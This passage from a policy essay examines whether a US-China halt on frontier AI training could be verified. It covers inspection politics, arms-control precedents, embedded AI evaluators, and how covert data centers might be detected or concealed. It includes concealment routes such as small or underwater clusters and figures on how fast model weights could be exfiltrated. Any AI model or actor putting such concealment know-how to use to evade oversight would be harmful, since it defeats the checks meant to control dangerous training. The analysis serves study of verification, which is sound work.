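Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. To deny China advanced hardware, the United States has to know where the hardware goes, and they admit that it often doesn't. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. An embargo can work despite some leakage, since it slows a rival even when it doesn't stop it. Leakage matters more under a halt, because the missing chips might be enough for a banned run. These cases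 therefore weaken the argument for a halt, though the chips involved could have been tracked properly and weren't.

### Laws, orders and the American version of fusion

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a treaty would bind only the United States. They say American firms would obey it because courts enforce the law, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms did not.

This concern has some merit, since an American company that received an unlawful order could sue, and the trial might expose the project. The Party could use its power over companies to make them train models in secret, but it could also make them stop, perhaps faster than Washington could. Whether Chinese firms kept to a halt would therefore depend largely on the leadership's intent.

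The United States has been drawing its own AI companies into military work. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won Pentagon contracts that month. According to American and British research reports cited by Asia Times, the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and, as part of a larger targeting system, in strikes on 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

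If Beijing applied the Pentagon's test of "close formal or informal association", it could put all four companies on a list of American military companies. It would have better evidence for listing them than the Pentagon published about Alibaba or Baidu.

Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon shows how the two systems are alike and how they differ. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened either to bar the company from government work or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Days later the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk.

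Anthropic sued, and in August the court ruled largely in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. Washington also tries to make AI companies serve military purposes, but an American company could refuse in public and win in court. A covert project that needed such a company's cooperation would be harder to hide. The two countries differ in this respect, which supports part of what Dodge and Hochberg say about the rule of law.

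It would not help a Chinese inspector tell what an American data center was being used for. The court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with its model, so an inspector who relied on Anthropic's records could not directly see it either.

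## Why does Beijing resist foreign inspection?

Foreign inspectors already visit chemical plants in China for the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and a few civilian nuclear facilities there for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Beijing therefore accepts inspection in principle, but it has fought over who can order an inspection, what evidence is needed, and what inspectors may do with unrelated information they learn.

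China seems never to have published a position on inspecting data centers under a halt, and nobody has formally proposed such a halt to it. The objections attributed to Beijing come from its statements about other weapons, from Chinese scholars, and from Western analysts who ask what a government in its position ought to fear.

| Objection | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Inspectors would see military secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty | Official statements on chemical weapons (1993) and nuclear tests (1996) |
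| Inspectors would spy | Official statement on nuclear tests (1996) |
| The side with better intelligence would decide who gets inspected | Official position in the nuclear test-ban talks |
| Openness would show how weak the weaker side is | Chinese scholarship on nuclear forces |
| Inspectors would help an enemy choose targets | Mostly Western inference |
| Inspection would interfere in internal affairs | Official language on sovereignty, which Western analysts extend to AI inspectors |

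None of the official statements about inspectors concerns AI.

### The test-ban talks

The best evidence of how Beijing bargains over inspection comes from the 1994–1996 Geneva talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which also bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* says that the CTBT was the first major multilateral disarmament treaty China helped negotiate from beginning to end, and that Beijing held out late in the talks over possible abuse of on-site inspections.

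The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions and airborne radioactive material. Members can request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event. China wanted each inspection to require approval by two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, while the United States wanted an easier rule. In August 1996 they agreed to require votes from 30 of the council's 51 members. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. China had signed that convention in January 1993, so it was asking for more protection from inspection than it had accepted three years earlier.

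The *Yinhe* incident in the summer of 1993 may help explain the change. The United States claimed to have intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found no such ingredients. Washington did not apologise. Sha Zukang, who led the Chinese side at that inspection, later became China's ambassador to the test-ban talks.

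According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, Sha objected that the treaty gave intelligence from national technical means (a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools) the same standing as the sensor network's data, despite China's consistent opposition. Every member can examine the network's data, but each government decides how much of its own intelligence to show. The United States had far more intelligence than China, so a rule that let both countries use it to request inspections favoured the United States, even though it applied equally to both.

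Undated notes on the Federation of American Scientists website seem to record a Chinese speaker proposing that all the countries concerned have the same level of verification technology, so that one or two of them could not reach "one-sided conclusions". A halt in AI development would raise the same problem, because Washington would probably have better satellites and could accuse China of violations at a site based on evidence that Beijing was not allowed to see.

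China lost the argument over intelligence but signed the treaty anyway. In its signing declaration, it endorsed the treaty's verification measures and firmly opposed any abuse of them, including espionage, that infringed its sovereignty or harmed its legitimate security interests. Zou writes that Beijing considered the text the best it could get and wanted a peaceful environment for economic development.

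In another part of the talks, China offered more access than anyone had asked for, because it wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as mining. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) quotes Sha proposing "an effective international on-site monitoring mechanism for the whole process". This monitoring would have been highly sensitive, since foreigners would have watched China set off nuclear devices. Other countries turned the offer down because they feared that such explosions would help nuclear weapon designers, but Beijing had been willing to grant access in return for something it wanted.

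The finished treaty also requires its organisation to request only the information it needs and to protect what it learns about civil and military facilities (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). These rules have the same aim as Daley's filterability, but they depend on the inspectors keeping a promise.

Even the less intrusive parts of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have taken decades to carry out. China is responsible for 12 facilities in the treaty's monitoring network. It had installed a station in Kunming to detect low-frequency sound from explosions by 2013, according to the treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2013), but the station was certified only in October 2025, according to Global Times (2025). At least five other Chinese stations may have been certified earlier, since a Chinese statement published by CTBTO (2022) counted five that were certified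 and sending data in real time. The treaty is not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so nobody can yet demand an inspection under it.

### What Beijing has accepted, and what it has refused

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited its declared sites hundreds of times. The terms suited China fairly well because the convention applies the same rules to every member, lets a country reject individual inspectors in advance, and obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. When it signed, Beijing warned other members not to abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so China's acceptance of them has not been tested.

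China's nuclear arrangements are much looser. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to the IAEA, but it exempts the five recognised nuclear powers, including China. China volunteers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect. China also has an Additional Protocol, an agreement that in other countries gives the IAEA wider information and access. China's version deals mainly with its nuclear cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classes it as "partial".

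Exempting military sites from inspection wouldn't work for a halt. The IAEA can leave Chinese weapons plants alone because everyone already accepts that China has nuclear weapons. If a halt exempted military computing, a government that wanted to cheat could do the banned training run there.

Beijing has refused to join the nuclear limits that the United States and Russia negotiated. When the Trump administration pressed it to take part in 2020, Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's arms control chief, answered that China would gladly do so once the United States came down to China's level. The ministry's *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) still puts "special and primary responsibility" for disarmament on the countries with the largest arsenals. Although China's arsenal has been growing fast, the ministry said in an April 2026 paper that China has never competed with others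 over the number of its weapons.

This refusal is more about unequal arsenals than about inspectors. Beijing could similarly insist that the country with the most AI chips stop first or give some up. A halt on equal terms would preserve the American lead, and inspection would then enforce an arrangement that China disliked from the start.

The 2025 paper is also the clearest official guide to how Beijing would negotiate the details. It says that verification must be part of a specific treaty, that countries should not design a universal template in advance, and that technical work should proceed by consensus, starting with the easier tasks. It supports research on verification, so Chinese experts could probably help test methods for checking AI chips. But Beijing would be unlikely to accept those methods before it knew what the agreement would forbid.

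### What inspectors could learn about China's AI

A visit to a data center might show how many Chinese-made chips work, how often they fail and how far their owner depends on smuggled foreign ones. American officials could use that knowledge to aim their export controls at China's weakest point. This is an inference, but it resembles an argument Chinese scholars have made about nuclear weapons. Wu Riqiang argued in 2013 that China's small arsenal deterred attack partly because an enemy that didn't know how many weapons China had, or where they were, couldn't be confident of destroying them all.

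Some Americans who favour AI talks give reasons that support Beijing's resistance to inspection. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials recommended the talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A resident inspector would learn far more than diplomats could from those talks.

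The fear that inspections would help an adversary choose targets comes mainly from the Western literature on arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that a visit to a missile base can show how to attack it, and this applies to some extent to AI. Satellites can already find a large data center, but an inspector might see which substation or cooling plant it can't run without. That would be as useful for planning sabotage as for planning an airstrike.

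Chinese officials already describe American AI as a security threat. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to NDTV's *Explained*. His ministry seems very unlikely to welcome an American monitoring device in that infrastructure, especially after Beijing's dispute with Nvidia over possible tracking functions in the company's chips.

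The objection about internal affairs is the vaguest. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The passage doesn't mention inspectors, but Beijing could easily extend the principle to them, particularly if they wanted to interview researchers or protect whistleblowers, as the MIRI draft proposes. Counting chips would be easier to defend as a technical matter.

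### The laws an inspector would meet

Without special rules, Chinese law would make many ordinary inspection tasks risky. The Counter-Espionage Law, which China revised in 2023, covers state secrets and other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", but doesn't define those interests. The law might therefore cover an inspector's record of when a data center drew the most power.

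China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in the country to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might not count as either, but a cautious company would probably ask for approval before handing over its training logs. The State Secrets Law also lets the government classify information about science and technology, as well as defence. A 2024 revision extended protection to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but might cause harm if released.

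A treaty is still possible under these laws. The Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties, and Beijing could write exemptions for AI inspectors, who would also need immunity from arrest.

The Chinese staff whom inspectors interviewed would be harder to protect. An engineer might answer a question about a training run and learn later that an official thought he had said too much. Vague secrecy laws can silence people even when nobody enforces them. So if a halt relied on interviews, Beijing would have to tell its citizens clearly what they could say, and they would have to believe it.

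### What Chinese officials and scholars say about AI

When the heads of three American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing was suspicious of their motives. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* also quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Beijing's reply didn't discuss inspection. CNA notes, however, that China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic favours, and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing.

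Some Chinese institutions take the danger of AI seriously. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the article doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

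A government's view of how dangerous AI is affects how much inspection it will accept. Writing about AI relations in general, Qi Haotian of Peking University argued in a 2025 journal article that differing judgments of AI risk make states unequally willing to cooperate and take safety measures. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a state accepted filtered inspection because the halt was worth 10 to it and the losses came to 8. If Beijing thought the halt was worth only 6, it would refuse the same inspection.

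The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing has held 14 rounds of unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In the center's June 2026 collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao writes that mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust complicate arms control talks. He would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as assessing technical risks.

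Two months later Xiao, the center's deputy director, suggested shared methods for evaluating models, incident reports, emergency contacts and a joint technical working group. She considers the main obstacles political rather than technical. All of her measures let each government choose what to tell the other, and none would catch a government that lied. Even these exchanges could expose sensitive information, and Paul Triolo told VOA that whether an incident channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected it.

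Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), goes a little further. CICIR is a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, so his opinions may reflect official thinking more closely than a university scholar's, though they aren't government policy. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that draws on the South China Morning Post, summarises the proposal Liu made in September 2026, just after the Washington summit.

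Liu wants the two countries to develop a common language for AI risk before they attempt comprehensive rules. They would agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, what counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. They would not need to share model parameters or core technologies. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their most advanced models are closed to outsiders.

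Inspectors could check a halt without violating Liu's condition about parameters and technologies, because they don't need a model's weights to know how many operations its training run used. Liu doesn't say he would accept such a check, though. He also thinks AI changes too fast for fixed red lines and prefers responses that adjust to the risk. That may be sensible for managing accidents, but it would make a halt harder to check, because inspectors can't tell whether a country has crossed a limit until the parties have set one.

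### Secrecy for the weak and secrecy for cheats

All of these objections would also be useful to a government breaking the agreement. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the charge "completely groundless" and cited the CTBTO, whose sensors had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test.

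New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* finds the American charge "highly credible", partly because China could have muffled the explosion. It cites a 2002 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that sensors could reliably identify an unconcealed explosion of one kiloton anywhere, and one about a tenth that size in hard rock in many regions. A smaller or muffled test might escape them. China could therefore have conducted a test that the sensors missed, but that possibility doesn't prove it did. An inspection might have revealed more, but the treaty that provides for inspections isn't in force. If China is innocent, its refusal to ratify the treaty, like Washington's, has helped deprive it of a way to show that.

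The best argument on Beijing's behalf is that disclosure can harm China more than the United States, even when both disclose equally. Suppose the United States has 100 AI sites and China has 20. Each knows where half of the other's sites are, and either could disable 15 in a crisis. The United States would then keep 85 sites, and China would keep 10 because the Americans could find only 10 to attack. If both countries declared every site, the United States would still keep 85, but China would keep only five.

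These invented numbers probably overstate the harm, since neither country can hide half of its big data centers. They are more realistic for small military clusters. The argument also gets weaker as China catches up, and it can't show that a particular refusal of access hides a weakness rather than a violation. Inspectors in Saddam Hussein's Iraq faced the same problem.

Better privacy technology would answer only part of this objection. It might let a monitor confirm that a job stayed under the limit without learning anything else about it. But the MIRI draft's register would still list the number and type of chips at every site, which is much of what the weaker side would want to hide. Without an accurate count, nobody could tell whether enough chips were missing for a banned run.

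## Would the United States accept the inspections it asks of China?

The United States has written into its own treaties and laws many of the objections that Beijing raises to foreign inspectors. It lets international inspectors into chemical plants and civilian nuclear facilities, but it has kept the right to turn them away where it thinks its security is at stake. China would presumably demand the same right under a halt, and each country could then train a banned model in places the other couldn't inspect.

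### The nuclear exclusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to accept inspections. President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless promised in 1967 to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those of direct importance to national security. According to a letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States wanted to show other countries that inspections would not put them at a commercial disadvantage by adding costs or exposing trade secrets. The offer was critical to winning the support of Germany and Japan.

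In 1998 the United States signed its own Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Article 1.b lets the United States exclude any activity "with direct national security significance", along with associated places and information, and the United States alone decides what qualifies. The State Department's analysis says that the country will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some at civilian sites, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts" this. An older American agreement with the IAEA has the same exclusion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

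Congress was blunter in the findings that open its 2006 law on the protocol, declaring in the U.S. Code's *§ 8101. Findings* that the United States "will not allow any inspection activities" at such places. The same law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, closes to inspectors every current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. It also forbids them to take environmental samples unless the president determines, among other things, that sampling would help the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons, not counting any help from setting a good example.

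In a halt, such an exclusion would do as much damage as an exemption for Chinese military sites. If China copied Article 1.b, it could close an Alibaba data center to inspectors by deciding that the work there mattered to national security, and nobody could overrule that decision. Washington wrote this clause for itself but would surely reject it from Beijing.

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so an AI version of the 2006 law would shut inspectors out of their supercomputers. Intelligence agencies would expect the same exclusion, and it could also spread to private companies. Under the defence procurement rule *National security exclusion*, a contractor that has to report Pentagon work to the IAEA notifies the official in charge, who carries out a security assessment. A similar rule for AI might let a cloud company declare a building but keep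 inspectors out of the halls where it does military work. Even small halls could hold enough chips for a banned run.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but five years of serious effort would make it possible. They also advise governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can. Moving classified jobs into separate buildings would make it easier to open the commercial ones to inspectors, but someone would still have to check the classified ones.

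### The chemical weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, so the United States could not claim the kind of exemption that nuclear powers have. Congress instead wrote protections into the U.S. law that implements the convention. The table lists the main rules, from the U.S. Code, and what they might mean for AI.

| Rule in the 1998 law | Possible equivalent under a halt |
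|---|---|
| The president may refuse an inspection that might threaten national security | A classified data center stays closed |
| If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause | Evidence from Beijing has to persuade an American judge |
| No sample may go to a laboratory abroad | Inspectors can't send training logs or copies of chip memory to China for analysis |
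| Inspectors may not see research or personnel data unless the convention requires it | The treaty has to demand training records explicitly |
| An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team | A Chinese inspector is never alone with the chips |
| The president may reject an inspector as a risk to security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision | The best AI engineers are the likeliest to be turned away |

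The president's power of refusal is the most serious of these. It lets one person stop a challenge inspection, whereas the convention requires a three-quarters vote of its council. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to choose between US law and the treaty.

Warrants matter more for companies, because the government can consent to a search of its own buildings. A private owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". For a routine visit, the government can then get an administrative warrant, which a judge must issue promptly if the application shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it properly. A warrant for a challenge inspection requires evidence that somebody has probably broken the law. Beijing might not want to disclose evidence that came from a spy. A contested warrant could also use up much of the week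 that a hidden cluster would need. American officials could defend the warrant requirement as ordinary constitutional protection, but Chinese officials would notice that it slows only their inspectors.

The 1998 law also assumes that inspections will be rare. To get a warrant for a routine inspection of most kinds of plant, the government must show that the site has not had more than one such inspection that year. The MIRI draft, by contrast, allows resident inspectors.

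Some of the protections are sensible and would do little to weaken a halt. Congress barred environmental and workplace-safety officials from accompanying the inspectors, according to the U.S. Code, presumably to reassure companies that a treaty visit wouldn't become an environmental or safety inspection. AI companies would probably want a similar promise that regulators interested in their training data couldn't come along.

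Congress could write a more generous law for a halt, but it might not do so quickly. The United States signed the nuclear protocol in June 1998 and took more than eight years, until December 2006, to enact the law to carry it out, even though the protocol was voluntary and had an escape clause. The MIRI draft gives each country only 120 days to gather its chips into declared sites.

### The biological weapons protocol

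In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection agreement altogether. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but contains no means of verification, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that by July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text even with changes.

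USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives Mahley's reasons in full. He thought the inspections would find almost nothing. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing, so no list would stay complete. His government had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

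He also thought the inspections would do harm. Visitors could work out trade secrets from a plant's capacity or the arrangement of its equipment. A company that used the draft's protections to hide those secrets might look guilty. Because the United States had the most extensive biodefense program of any participant, it had the most national security interests at risk. Finally, he said parts of the text violated conditions the United States needed for ratification, which requires the Senate's consent.

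Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. If she was right, the refusal reflected one administration's judgment, and another administration might decide differently about AI.

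Mahley's first complaint applies only partly to AI. He contrasted biology with chemical weapons, whose ingredients come from a limited number of recognizable plants. Large AI data centers resemble those plants, but a cluster of a few dozen chips is closer to a biology laboratory. His complaint about harm applies almost unchanged, because an AI company's chip count suggests how many customers it can serve, just as a factory's capacity suggests the size of its market.

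The United States has admitted a rival's inspectors before, under the INF Treaty. Based on this record, it would probably accept escorted visits to commercial data centers but refuse them at weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. It would be unlikely to accept the same restrictions on inspections in China.

### What an inspector could take home

Many technical methods for checking AI chips are not ready, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical access can often replace them. So the sooner the two countries signed a halt, the more people they would have to let into their buildings. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. They admit that their draft agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information, but they accept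 both because they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

Training methods would be the easiest thing to steal, because an inspector can memorize a good idea. The MIRI draft requires developers to report their code before a medium-sized training run, and that code could reveal their methods. Those runs would be small by current standards, but a technique that makes a small run cheaper may also work in a large one.

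Nobody can memorise a model's weights, so a thief would have to copy them. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 500 gigabytes. A hidden connection carrying a billion bits a second could send that out in 67 minutes, and one a thousand times slower would need about 46 days. A resident inspector or a tampered camera would be on site long enough for either. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the work developers must start early. This would also protect the weights from hackers, who are a threat with or without a treaty.

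A halt would make stolen weights more valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, so an American model stolen during a race might save China about six months. Under a halt, the stolen model might remain among the best in the world until the halt ended. Stolen training methods would be less useful while both countries complied, but they would give China a better start if the agreement collapsed.

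### American evaluators and Chinese inspectors

AI companies have started letting outsiders in for other reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade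 secrets.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the groups may see source code, training data and unfinished models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

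The government has contributed less. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one way of testing. The accord is one page long, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

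Accepting a Chinese inspector would go far beyond these arrangements. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first one Anthropic named, was already its business partner. A company could sue an American evaluator that sold its secrets, but a Chinese inspector would answer to a rival government, would probably have immunity from arrest, and would eventually return to China. Anthropic won't show its model architecture even to METR, so it would be very unlikely to show it to a Chinese inspector voluntarily.

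American evaluators would do little to reassure Beijing. They study whether a company's models are dangerous and whether its safeguards work. They don't search for undeclared data centers or enter classified ones, the places where Chinese officials would most suspect a covert program. Beijing would also have little reason to trust Americans chosen by an American company.

The pledges could still be useful practice, because companies will learn which systems they can open without exposing everything else. METR's right to challenge a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material might also suit a treaty, since inspectors need a way to report that the host has withheld something important.

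### More to lose and more to learn

Mahley's point about biodefense, that the side with more worth hiding loses more from equal access, also applies here. In AI, that is mostly the United States. If each country's inspectors spent a month in the other's best laboratory, the Chinese team would probably bring home more that its own engineers could use. Some leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, already publish their weights, so American inspectors would have less to steal.

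Inspections in China would teach Americans something valuable, particularly about how well Chinese chips work. Washington wants wide access there because it fears a covert program, but a reciprocal treaty would require it to grant the same access at home. Narrower inspection rights would protect American laboratories better but catch fewer Chinese violations.

The same imbalance might make a halt more attractive to China, because inspecting American laboratories closely would partly compensate it for staying in second place. American officials would know this, and many would take China's willingness to sign as a reason to keep its inspectors out.

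## How large a covert program could intelligence find without inspectors?

If the United States and China kept each other's inspectors out, they would have to rely on national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted signals, and on people willing to talk. This intelligence would probably reveal an undeclared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and perhaps one with 10,000. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and the MIRI draft's training limit is so low that some could exceed it.

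Scher and colleagues judge that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear whether clusters of 1,000 could be found, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They base this on buildings, power use and public reporting rather than on tests, but later research gives their judgment some support.

### What shows from outside

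AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how that equipment changes with the size of the site. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit into about 2,000 square meters, but they need large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, versus 43 percent of larger ones.

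Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels can cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing about the outside reveals what it holds.

One small test fits this pattern. Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

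Analysts can sometimes also tell whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* concludes that one building is operating, because the moving fans on its cooling towers left colored traces in a satellite image. It estimates that the site has 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 megawatts of computing equipment.

But nobody was hiding that building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group finds candidates through news, satellite images and earlier research, then studies them using permits and company disclosures. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch also uses permits for gas turbines. A government with a secret data center is unlikely to publish its permits, so Epoch's results in America may not carry over to a covert site in China. Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centers, but a map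 of known sites can't show how many are missing from it.

A site's electricity supply could also help reveal it. Scher and colleagues point out that large sites need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images, and that the work of burying them would be visible too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating how many operations a site has performed from the energy it receives. Economists have similarly compared China's growth figures with its energy consumption. Estimates based on energy are coarse, though, and would probably reveal only large violations.

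High power consumption doesn't prove that a site contains AI chips either, because aluminum smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure it hasn't become a data center, but this option isn't available without inspectors.

Searching for smaller sites also takes longer, because there are more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate for sites above 10 megawatts probably leaves out many in China.

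Ten megawatts will also power more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts now, and projects 904,000 and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts would power about 8,400 H100-equivalents at today's ratio and about 23,000 at the projected one. A site just small enough to escape Clymer's program could therefore hold nearly three times as much computing. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient chips.

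### When the owner is hiding it

All these estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, but hidden sites matter most for a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000. They admit that this is highly uncertain.

The most detailed study of concealment, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), considers an extreme example of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. Once such a site was running, thermal satellites would probably miss it because the sea would disperse the heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, though ships and wind farms make a similar hum. The microphones would usually have to be inside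 the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast.

Building the site would be much harder to hide. Teague and colleagues report that only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. Analysts can track those ships and watch the shipyards that can make the pressure vessels.

Repairs might also expose a data center on the seabed. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Not all of them would require a visit, but Teague and colleagues expect maintenance to create regular activity at the surface that satellites could detect. They consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground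 sites or ordinary industrial buildings, where technicians can come and go.

On land, too, analysts have a better chance of finding a site while it is under construction. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to start mapping clusters before an agreement takes effect, because they might never notice a site finished before they began looking. Satellites would be little help if a government used a known commercial data center for a banned run, since the building would look the same as before.

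### Purchases and intercepted messages

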